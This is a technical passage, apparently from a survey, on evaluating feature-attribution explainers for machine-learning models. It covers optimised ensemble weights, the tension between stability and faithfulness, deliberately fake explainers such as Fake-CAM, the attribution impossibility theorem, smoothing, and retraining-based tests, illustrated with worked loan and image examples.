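The best single explainer scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on the skin images (lower is better). Voting with all ten explainers was worse on ImageNet and gave mixed results on the skin images. A plain average was worse on both, at 0.37 and 0.57. Selecting explainers before voting made every voting rule better than the best single explainer.

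On ImageNet, however, the best single explainer beat every selected vote on a related measure based on how often masking changes the prediction (0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43, where lower is again better). Some of the improvement elsewhere may come simply from leaving out weak explainers.

The selection is also circular. Nobody knows the true ranking, so Xu and colleagues use the ensemble's own ranking instead when they check the noise formula. This can find explainers that scatter around a consensus in the expected way, but the consensus itself may be wrong.

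### Choosing weights by optimisation

The methods so far score each explainer separately. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, look for the weights that give the ensemble itself the best score. Their method works for any measure of the form

Q(φ) = E‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²

where γ₁ extracts something from the attribution, γ₂ is what it should equal, and lower is better. Infidelity fits directly. γ₁ is the random change to the input and γ₂ is the actual fall in the output.

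Write eᵢ = γ₁φᵢ − γ₂ for the error of explainer i. Because the weights ωᵢ add up to 1, the ensemble's error is the weighted average of the separate errors. Its score is therefore

Q(φ_ω) = E‖Σᵢ ωᵢeᵢ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢωⱼAᵢⱼ = ωᵀAω, with Aᵢⱼ = E[eᵢ · eⱼ]

The diagonal of the matrix A contains each explainer's own score, and the other entries measure how closely two explainers' errors align. Minimising ωᵀAω over non-negative weights that sum to 1 is a *quadratic program*. Every local minimum of this problem is also a global minimum, so standard software can solve it reliably.

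With two explainers, the best weight for the first is

ω₁ = (A₂₂ − A₁₂) / (A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 2A₁₂)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Suppose their scores are 1 and 4 and their errors are unrelated, so A₁₂ = 0. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the ensemble scores 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. This beats both explainers. Equal weights would give 1.25, which is worse than using the better explainer alone.

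The improvement comes from diversity. Decker and colleagues prove that, for any weights,

Q(φ_ω) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Q(φᵢ) − E[ Σᵢ ωᵢ ‖γ₁(φᵢ − φ_ω)‖² ]

The last term measures how much the explainers differ from the ensemble. It can only lower the score, so the ensemble is never worse than the weighted average of its members. In the example, that average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and the last term removes half of it. The algebra is the same as in Rieger and Hansen's proof, but the target is one an evaluator can measure instead of an unknown true explanation.

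The theorem needs a small correction when the measure is average sensitivity, because the target γ₂ is then the explanation of a neighbouring input, which is different for each explainer. For example, two constant explainers that return (1,0) and (0,1) both have a sensitivity of 0. With equal weights their diversity term is 0.5, so the printed formula would give the ensemble a sensitivity of −0.5, which is impossible for a squared distance. The quadratic program still works if eᵢ is the change in explainer i's output between the input and the neighbour. The ensemble then benefits from diversity in how the explanations change rather than in their content.

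Diversity of this kind can improve stability without improving correctness. Suppose the ensemble consists of the correct explainer for the loan model and one that gives the correct attributions in reverse order. When the input moves to (1.1, 0.9, 1), their attributions change by (0.3, −0.1, 0) and (0, −0.1, 0.3). Each change has a squared size of 0.1, and their dot product is 0.01. Weights of ½ and ½ minimize the ensemble's squared change, at 0.055. The ensemble is nearly twice as stable as the correct explainer by this measure, but its attribution is (1.5, 1, 1.5), which makes repayment history as important as postcode.

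### Stability and faithfulness of the optimised ensembles

Decker and colleagues calculated separate weights for each image, using 50 random changes, and tested the ensembles on 200 new changes. They also proved an upper limit on how much worse the ensemble's score can be than with the best possible weights. The limit holds with high probability and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of changes used to choose the weights, so four times as many changes would halve it.

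They compared weights that minimise average sensitivity (robustness weights), infidelity (faithfulness weights) or the sum of the two. Seven gradient-based explainers gave these results for VGG16, an image network, on 500 ImageNet photographs. Lower values mean greater stability.

| Explanation | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness weights | 0.424 | 0.543 |
| Weights for both | 0.456 | 0.584 |
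| Guided Backpropagation, the most stable single explainer | 0.515 | 0.650 |
| Variance-adjusted average | 0.582 | 0.700 |
| Plain average | 0.596 | 0.734 |
| Faithfulness weights | 0.644 | 0.833 |

The ensemble with robustness weights was more stable than any of its members. Vascotto and colleagues consider it desirable for a robustness score never to rank an ensemble as more robust than its most robust member. These results show that sensitivity lacks this property, and there is no good reason it should have it, since the members' independent fluctuations partly cancel out.

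The faithfulness weights produced the least stable of the five ensembles. Decker and colleagues measured infidelity, where lower is again better, on a different set of networks that excludes VGG16 and with a partly different set of explainers.

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Robustness weights | Weights for both | Faithfulness weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.514 | 2.390 |
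| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.729 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.335 |

Robustness weights did slightly worse than a plain average on the three convolutional networks at the top, by about 1% or less, and better on the two transformers, by 9% and 3%. They beat the best single explainer only on SwinT, and narrowly. Faithfulness correlation followed the same pattern. Choosing weights for stability therefore did not reliably improve faithfulness here. Infidelity fell on every network when the weights were chosen for faithfulness instead.

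Robustness weights did better in another test on ResNet18. When Decker and colleagues removed the 30% of pixels that each explanation ranked highest, their measure of the model's confidence fell by 7.17 with robustness weights, 6.12 with faithfulness weights and 5.68 with a plain average (a larger fall is better). Robustness weights also had lower infidelity than the plain average in this test, so the choice of explainers seems to matter. This set included Guided Backpropagation, which was by far the most stable of the seven explainers on ResNet18 and did well at finding pixels whose removal lowered the output. But it fails the parameter randomisation test, so an ensemble that relies on it may have the same fault.

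The best weights varied between images, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. This raises again the problem Bobek and colleagues warned about. The quadratic program uses the same weights for an image and its neighbours when it compares them. But rerunning the whole procedure on a slightly different image could change the weights, and the explanation might then change more than the program predicted.

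For VGG16, finding robustness weights took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 seconds for faithfulness weights, because every explainer has to run on every neighbour. Adding explainers improved stability on ResNet18 up to a point, with average sensitivity falling from 0.52 with two explainers to 0.41 with five and staying there with seven. Decker and colleagues recommend a diverse set of explainers, since a weakness they all share can carry over to the ensemble.

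### Why a constant explainer would take all the weight

A much worse result is possible if one member of the ensemble ignores the model. In the loan example, the correct explainer's squared change is 0.1, the constant explainer's is 0, and their product is 0. If ω is the correct explainer's weight, the program minimises

ωᵀAω = 0.1ω²

The solution is ω = 0, which gives the constant explainer all the weight, so the ensemble returns (0,0,1) for every applicant. The same happens with any number of explainers, as long as the others' explanations change and no mixture of them cancels those changes exactly. More samples or a better solver would not help, because (0,0,1) is the most stable explanation.

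Nobody would include this explainer on purpose, but an explainer that depends only weakly on the model, such as one that mostly traces outlines in a picture, can gain weight for the same reason.

The error can spread to other measures that use the ensemble. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) combines explainers in this way to test whether a model's explanations are less stable for some groups of people, such as Black women, than for others. The user or an optimiser sets the weights. If the optimiser chose the most stable mixture and a constant explainer were available, every group would have perfect stability, and the test would find no disparity in any model.

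Minimising infidelity instead gives the correct explainer all the weight, because its infidelity is 0 and the constant explainer's is 3.67. The combined objective, which Decker and colleagues recommend as the default, is less safe than it looks. They divide each measure's matrix by its overall size so that the two are comparable. In this example, each matrix has only one entry that isn't zero, and the division turns both entries into 1. The program then minimises

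ω² + (1 − ω)²

and gives each explainer half the weight. The small, justified change in the correct explanation counts as much against it as the constant explainer's complete failure counts against the other. Without the division, the correct explainer would have got 97%.

Decker and colleagues also describe a version of the parameter randomisation test that could go into the objective. It subtracts the squared distance between the explanations of the trained and the randomised model, so an explainer gains by responding to the parameters. With the random weights from the earlier example, the correct attribution moves from (3, 1, 0) to (−0.5, 2, 1.2), a squared distance of 14.69. If λ is the importance of this term, the program minimises

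(0.1 − 14.69λ) ω²

Any λ above about 0.007 moves all the weight from the constant explainer to the correct one. But the subtraction can create false minimums, so the program is no longer guaranteed to find the best answer easily. The new term also can't distinguish the correct explainer from the one that reverses its list, because their explanations change equally. Infidelity can distinguish them, because removing repayment history leaves the prediction at 4, while the reversed list implies it should fall to 1.

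## Why a consistent explanation can be wrong and a correct one inconsistent

Infidelity catches errors that self-consistency misses, but many studies still treat consistency as a sign of correctness. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. Two explanations ought to match, because the model reached both predictions in the same way.
2. A correct explainer would therefore give matching explanations.
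3. An incorrect explainer probably would not.

A correct explainer can be inconsistent if the model sometimes reaches similar predictions in different ways, so consistency isn't necessary for correctness. It isn't sufficient either if an incorrect explainer can repeat its mistakes. Consistency may still be evidence of correctness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often each case occurs.

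### Repeated explanations reveal noise but not bias

The cleanest case is a randomised explainer that runs twice on the same input and model, since the two explanations certainly ought to match. Write the attribution from run r as

φ_r = φ* + b + ε_r

where φ* is the correct attribution, the *bias* b is the error that recurs on every run, and the *noise* ε_r is the error that changes from run to run. Suppose that the noise averages zero, is independent between runs and has an average squared length of σ². The average squared error is then

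E‖φ_r − φ*‖² = ‖b‖² + σ²

because the cross term, 2b·ε_r, averages zero. Comparing two runs gives something else:

E‖φ₁ − φ₂‖² = E‖ε₁ − ε₂‖² = 2σ²

The correct attribution and the bias b both cancel when runs are compared, so more runs would improve the estimate of the variance σ² but would never reveal b.

| Explainer | Squared bias | Noise variance | Average squared distance between runs | Average squared error |
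|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

B looks four times as consistent as A when measured by the squared distance between runs, but its error is nearly three times as large. Averaging ten runs divides the noise variance by ten but does not change the bias, so A's error falls to 0.04 while B's falls only to 1.01.

An explanation can become less noisy without becoming more accurate. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes a method that samples many explanations and, for each feature, averages only the attributions near the middle. It proves that the result converges on the median of the sampled explanations and that its variance shrinks to zero, and it takes the shrinking variance to suggest that the method is correct. The method does estimate the median correctly, but how close the median is to φ* depends on the bias of the explainer that produced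 the samples.

For explainers with no randomness, such as the gradient or exact SHAP for tree models, all the error is bias, and rerunning them reveals nothing. An evaluator can compare neighbouring inputs instead, but this mixes three things together. If Δφ* is the change in the correct attribution between the inputs and Δb is the change in the bias, then

E‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² = ‖Δφ* + Δb‖² + 2σ²

When instability is measured as the difference between the explanations at two inputs, a bias that is the same at both cancels out, and a justified change in the explanation counts as instability. An explainer that always gives the same explanation has zero measured instability, even when the correct explanation changes by Δφ*, because its bias changes by exactly −Δφ*.

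Sarpong and Commey showed that the correct attribution depends on choices such as the baseline, so the bias has a definite size only after someone has made those choices.

### Fake-CAM and other consistent errors

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a useless explainer called *Fake-CAM* to expose weaknesses in evaluation scores. It works like Grad-CAM, but with weights chosen so that the heatmap is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top left corner, whatever the image. (The explainer that highlights everything but the corner, in the tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues, is a version of it.)

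Poppi and colleagues measure re-explanation with a score called *Coherency*. They multiply the image by its heatmap, explain the multiplied image and correlate the two heatmaps. *Average Drop* is the percentage of its confidence that the model loses when given only the multiplied image, so lower is better. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, weights each grid by how much the region it highlights raises the model's confidence. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

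| Explainer | Average Drop | Coherency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38% | 100% | 0.01% |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99% | 82.80% | 75.27% |
| Score-CAM | 8.61% | 98.12% | 78.14% |

Fake-CAM had perfect Coherency on all six networks in the study, as any explainer with a fixed heatmap would. Its Average Drop is also nearly perfect, because its heatmap is 1 almost everywhere and multiplying an image by 1 leaves it unchanged. Only its combined score is low, because that score is the harmonic mean of Coherency, 1 minus Average Drop, and 1 minus the share of the image that the heatmap highlights, and the last of these is almost zero for Fake-CAM.

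A slightly different fake gets past the combined score as well. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tests *HalfCAM*, which gives every pixel 0.5 except for one 0 and one 1. It highlights half as much as Fake-CAM, so if the network recognises the dimmed image just as confidently, the combined score is

3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75

or about the same as Grad-CAM's. In tests on four networks, HalfCAM did score about as well as real explainers. The paper's remedy is to replace Average Drop with a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first, then the lowest-ranked first, and compares the effects on the prediction. HalfCAM ranks almost all pixels equally, so the order makes little difference and the score is low. Coherency is still part of the new score, but the comparison with the model's behaviour is what catches the fake.

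An explainer can also depend on the input but not on the model, for example by returning the input itself as the explanation. Its Lipschitz estimate is 1 everywhere, better than the 3 that the correct explainer gets for 3x₁ + x₂, and its explanations stay the same when the model is retrained. The parameter randomisation test would detect this explainer, but it might not detect one that uses the network and gives the same explanation for every class. Two of the explainers that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested, FEM and ML-FEM, do this. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, they explain both scores with the same pixels.

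Requiring explanations to also look plausible wouldn't solve the problem. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared heatmaps with records of where people looked in each photograph. An explainer that always highlights the centre is perfectly stable and contains no information about the model, but its average correlation with these records was 0.35. That was higher than the correlation for five of the seven actual explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients at 0.19.

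### When a correct explanation has to change

In the two-unit network, the correct explanation changed sharply between neighbouring inputs. Preventing such changes can make an explainer less faithful. Suppose a lender's model scores loans of up to £20,000 by the applicant's income, and larger loans by repayment history. An applicant has a value of 1 for both features, and removing either one sets it to a baseline of 0. The applicant scores 1 whether they ask for £19,900 or £20,100. For the smaller loan, removing income lowers the score to 0 and removing repayment history has no effect. For the larger loan, it is the other way round. Removing the loan amount never changes the score. The correct attributions for income, repayment history and loan amount are therefore (1,0,0) for the smaller loan and (0,1,0) for the larger one.

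An explainer that gave the same explanation for both loans would be wrong about at least one of them. The best single explanation is (½, ½, 0), which has an infidelity of 0.17 for each loan if the evaluator removes one feature at a time. The correct explainer has an infidelity of 0, even though its explanation changes completely when the loan grows by £200.

Yeh and colleagues accept that some explanations are sensitive because the model is, and their results include an example. Their explainer *Square* minimises infidelity when square patches of an image are removed. On ImageNet it had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the unsmoothed versions of three standard explainers. It also had the highest maximum sensitivity, 1.33, compared with 0.93 to 1.16 for the other three. Square was bound to have low infidelity because it optimises that measure, but the result still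 shows that an unstable explainer can achieve it.

Guarantees of stability tend to depend on the model for the same reason. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove that relaxed forms of stability hold if the model's output changes slowly enough as features are masked. Most models lack this property, so Xue and colleagues developed a smoothing method that gives it to a classifier. The explanations then describe the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

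### No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Retraining creates a conflict that no improvement to the explainer can remove. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of the features can have all of these properties:

- *Faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the explainer gives it a larger attribution in the model at hand.
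- *Stable*: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Here, "stable" means stable under retraining rather than under small changes in the input, and "complete" does not mean that the attributions add up to the change in output.

The proof rests on the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first feature a larger attribution and another that does the reverse. In the earlier example, postcode and income always had the same value in the lender's data, and retraining turned 3x₁ + x₂ into x₁ + 3x₂. If a complete and stable ranking puts postcode first for the original model, it also does so for the retrained model, whose attribution of (1,3,0) requires income to come first. A ranking with income first fails for the original model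 in the same way. A tie avoids the contradiction but makes the ranking incomplete. The general proof is no longer than this, and Caraker and colleagues also verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

If training is equally likely to produce either model, any fixed order of the features is wrong half the time. Two retrained models will also differ half the time in which feature comes first.

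Correlation alone does not guarantee that two features will change order from one trained model to another. Caraker and colleagues argue that the Rashomon property holds for any data with correlated features, provided that training is random and has no built-in preference between them. But their proof gives each order a probability of one half, which also requires the features to be interchangeable in the data, including in how they relate to the outcome. If x₁ alone determines the outcome, good training will rank it first every time, even if x₂ is correlated with it. Their survey of 77 public datasets fits this: 92% had features with a correlation above 0.5, but only 68% had unstable rankings, based on a 10% threshold for how often a pair of features changes order. They used 20 models per dataset and warn that the true share with unstable rankings may be higher.

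The type of model affects how unevenly attribution is divided among correlated features. In gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to select leaves less for its correlated partners to explain in later trees. Caraker and colleagues derive that this feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much attribution as a partner, where ρ is their correlation, which is 5.3 times as much for ρ = 0.9. When they counted how often trees used each feature, which the theory treats as proportional to its attribution, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. In a random forest the trees are independent, so the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows.

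The theorem concerns *global* importance, which averages the size of a feature's attributions over many cases. The same proof also covers the ranking of features for a single applicant, because it needs only two models that rank the features differently. The theorem does not apply to a model that stays in use without retraining, whose ranking can be faithful and complete.

The theorem's definition of "faithful" also requires only that the ranking match the attributions, not that the attributions match the model. An explainer that always returned (1,2,3) would give a ranking with all three properties. The Rashomon property fails for this explainer, because its attributions never differ between models. So there is reason to suspect that an explainer is not responding to the models if it ranks two interchangeable features in the same order in every retrained model.

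### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, *DASH*, trains M models, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reports a tie between two features if the difference between their averages is too small to distinguish from chance. For the lender's two models, the averages are (2,2,0), so postcode and income tie.

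This discards the order of the tied features. Five interchangeable features have 5! = 120 possible orders, so a tie among them loses log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information about each model. Caraker and colleagues argue that little is lost, because the order would probably change if someone retrained the model. But if the lender uses 3x₁ + x₂, a rejected applicant who is shown the tie won't learn that postcode counted for more than income. For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues advise also reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning that they are unstable.

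Averaging is also expensive when two features differ only slightly. If their average attributions differ by Δ, and the difference varies between models with a standard deviation of σ, keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% requires

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

On a breast cancer dataset, Δ/σ was about 0.15 for the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so the formula gives about 120 models. In practice, 50 models were enough, but with 25, the order still changed about 30% of the time.

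### Smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness

None of this means that stability has to come at the cost of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an explainer's output over neighbouring inputs, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient, can improve both. They prove that

infidelity of the smoothed explanation ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the neighbours' explanations

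C₁ is small if the model responds to the same change in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with how far the explanations are from describing that response. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after the neighbours' errors have partly cancelled. For example, if C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is 0.5, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most 83% of the neighbours' average. If C₂ is 0.7, the limit is 117%, and an improvement is no longer certain. (The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 0.71, but the limit makes sense only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.)

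C₂ depends on bias and noise. Suppose the explanations of neighbouring inputs share a bias and have independent noise, the model responds in the same way at all of them, and the changes used to measure infidelity point equally in every direction. With enough neighbours, C₂ is then

‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + σ²)

This is 0 for explainer A and 0.91 for explainer B. Smoothing could remove all of A's error but only 9% of B's.

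The table shows some of the experimental results, where lower is better for both measures.

| Data and explainer | Maximum sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
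| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Smoothing did not raise infidelity in any of the 12 comparisons in the main experiment. However, the gain in stability predicted the gain in faithfulness poorly. On ImageNet, sensitivity fell by about half or more while infidelity barely changed, and on CIFAR-10, smoothing made the gradient more faithful but not more stable.

Yeh and colleagues use a function of two features, a and b, to explain how smoothing can help. The integer k is a − b rounded down. When a is larger than b, the function is a − k/2 if k is even and b + (k + 1)/2 if k is odd. At (20, 11.9) its value is 16 and its gradient is (1,0). At (20, 12.1) its value is 16.1 and its gradient is (0,1). Both gradients are right for tiny changes. But if b rises by 4, the function rises by 2 from either point, while the gradients imply rises of 0 and 4. Averaging the gradient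 over a wide area gives about (½, ½), which implies a rise of 2.

In this case, the instability does reveal an error. If two explanations imply effects that differ by 4 for the same change, and the actual effects are equal, at least one explanation must be off by 2 or more. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. The comparison with the model is essential. In the loan example, the actual effects of removing income or repayment history changed as much as the explanation did, so the instability revealed no error.

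In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that smoothing makes explanations more stable but reduces their fidelity. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 highest-ranked pixels in the two networks' gradients. Smoothing doubled the overlap, from 0.061 to 0.122. More smoothing also moved the explanations further from the original gradient, which Ye and Farnia count as a loss of fidelity.

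The two results are compatible because Yeh and colleagues compare explanations with the model's response to substantial changes in the input, while Ye and Farnia compare them with the unsmoothed gradient. For the function above, (½, ½) is 0.71 away from either gradient but predicts the effect of the larger change perfectly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) favours the smoothed target because, when a gradient fluctuates sharply, its average is more meaningful than its value at a single point. Ye and Farnia think the choice depends on the purpose, because fidelity matters more for finding out why a model made a mistake and stability matters more for discovering patterns in the data. Either way, an explainer can be smoothed too much. In the example, an average over a wide enough area is close to (½, ½) for every input, so the smoothed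 explainer is nearly constant.

### When consistency is good evidence

Consistency between runs reliably indicates which explainer is more accurate when the explainers have similar biases. Explainer B is more consistent than A because its noise variance is 0.3 lower, but its squared bias is 1 higher, so it is less accurate. If B's squared bias were only 0.2, its total error would be 0.3, and it would be more accurate than A as well as more consistent.

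The same reasoning applies to a larger collection of explainers. If squared bias and noise variance are unrelated, and their standard deviations across the explainers are s_b and s_n, the correlation between noise variance and total error is

s_n / √(s_n² + s_b²)

If noise varies three times as much as bias across explainers, the correlation between consistency and correctness is 0.95, and choosing the most consistent explainer works well. If bias varies three times as much as noise, the correlation is 0.32. It can be negative if the least noisy explainers tend to have the largest biases, as constant explainers do.

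This suggests that consistency is safe to use for tuning a single explainer. LIME with 5,000 altered inputs per explanation has about the same bias as LIME with 500 but less noise, so the more consistent version is very likely to be more accurate. Comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients by consistency is much riskier because their biases may be completely different.

Consistency is stronger evidence of correctness if the explainer also responds to changes in the model. Suppose half of the explainers being tested are accurate, and 90% of the accurate ones and 60% of the others pass a stability test. An explainer that passes then has a 60% chance of being accurate. Suppose a second test requires the explanation to change when someone edits the model. If 85% of the accurate explainers and only 15% of the others pass both tests, an explainer that passes both has an 85% chance of being accurate.

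Some errors would still pass the tests, such as the reversed attributions from earlier. A fixed bias, such as always adding 5 to the attribution for repayment history, would also pass because it cancels in every comparison. The tests' usefulness therefore depends on how common such errors are among the explainers people use. The percentages above are invented, and finding the real ones requires experiments on models whose correct attributions are known.

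## What experiments show about consistency and correctness

To test whether consistent explanations are more likely to be correct, researchers have to measure both properties. They measure consistency with stability scores. For correctness, most studies use faithfulness measures such as infidelity, which compare an explanation with the model's behaviour when features change. A few use models or simulations for which the correct explanation is known. Both ways of measuring correctness have flaws, which make any correlation with consistency hard to interpret.

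### Faithfulness measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example of how badly the measures can conflict. A model has four features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of zeros. Its output is 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Besides infidelity, the example uses two measures that depend only on an explanation's two highest-ranked features. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the output when all the other features are removed, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when those two are removed, so higher is better.

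| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But the features interact, and the two it ranks highest produce an output of only 1 by themselves, while the second and third features together produce 7.

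Shanklin and colleagues don't consider any of these measures mistaken. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation is meant to show, which altered inputs should test it and how to combine the results. An attribution might be meant to predict the size of each change in the output, or only to identify the features that the prediction depends on or those that are enough to support it.

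The choice can matter to a loan applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

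Some measures hardly test the explanation. Sarpong and Commey point out that one of them only checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, a check that every explainer with the completeness property passes automatically.

Measures often conflict on real models too. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that ranks 17 explainers on 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation came first on sufficiency but between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness measures. Raw attention, which uses a transformer's own attention weights as the explanation, came first on infidelity and last on a test that removes segments of the image.

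Klein and colleagues also checked whether measures of the same property agreed on an explainer's rank more closely than random ranks would. For DeepLIFT, Score-CAM, gradient × input and an explainer that covers up parts of the image, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases. A study may therefore find a link between faithfulness and stability with one faithfulness measure and the opposite link with another.

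### What retraining gets wrong

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") is designed to avoid this problem. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the explainer found the important pixels, accuracy should be low. In the original experiments, many popular explainers did no better than choosing pixels at random.

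In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result, then reversed the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. The table gives the retrained networks' percentage accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. STL-10 is a set of colour photographs with a higher resolution than CIFAR-10's.

| Explainer | MNIST, top pixels removed | MNIST, top pixels kept | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-10, kept | STL-10, removed | STL-10, kept |
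|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients came last in the test that removes the top-ranked pixels, where a lower score is better, and first in the test that keeps them, where a higher score is better. Both tests used the same explanations.

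Cai and colleagues argue that negative attributions can make a correct explainer do badly on ROAR. A handwritten 7 contains strokes that could also form a 1, and an explainer may correctly give these strokes negative attributions for the prediction "7". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions, so these strokes remain. In images of a 1, the same strokes count in favour of the prediction, so they are removed. A network retrained on the altered images can then learn that a shape like a 1 means 7, and its high accuracy counts against the explainer. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such leftover features become more informative about the class than they were before the removal.

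A second problem is that the retrained model can use features the original did not use. Suppose postcode and income always match in a lender's data, and the original model uses only postcode. The correct explanation ranks postcode first, but a model retrained without postcode would use income instead and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, postcode would appear not to matter.

Keeping the top features reduces both problems but creates another. An "explainer" that returned the image itself would keep the brightest strokes of each digit, and a new network could probably classify the digits well from those strokes. Cai and colleagues also support their test partly by noting that it ranks Integrated Gradients first, as one would expect from theory. That argument is weak because the test is meant to check whether this expectation is right.

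Their own results include an exception, from a test in which they saved time by adjusting only the network's last layer instead of retraining all of it. On the transformer SwinT, Integrated Gradients was then barely distinguishable from random. One possible cause they suggest is that effects can cancel along the path from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1,1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients returns (0,0), although removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1. It gives this same wrong answer wherever the two features are equal, so its explanations are perfectly stable along that line.

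### Testing the measures themselves

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, evaluate the measures instead of the explainers. Their framework, MetaQuantus, alters either the input or the network's parameters. If a measure is good, noise too slight to affect the prediction should leave its scores and its ranking of explainers about the same. Changes large enough to alter the prediction should make the scores clearly different, and worse. MetaQuantus averages four results, two for each requirement, into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

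These are some of the results on ImageNet. Pixel-Flipping is a deletion test.

| Measure | Overall | Same ranking after slight noise in the input | Same ranking after slight noise in the parameters | Worse score after a disrupted input | Worse score after disrupted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
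| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The ImageNet test compared three explainers, so two unrelated rankings would put a given explainer in the same place a third of the time. The rankings from faithfulness correlation agreed no more often than that, even though the noise was too slight to change the prediction. Many stability studies use faithfulness correlation as their measure of correctness. If its rankings are mostly chance, even a perfect stability score could not correlate with them.

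The two stability scores gave much steadier rankings. But when the researchers scrambled the network's parameters, the explanations became less stable in only 2% of cases, as measured by maximum sensitivity (last column). This is another reason not to read stability as a sign of quality, though it isn't necessarily a fault in the score, because an explainer can describe a scrambled network accurately.

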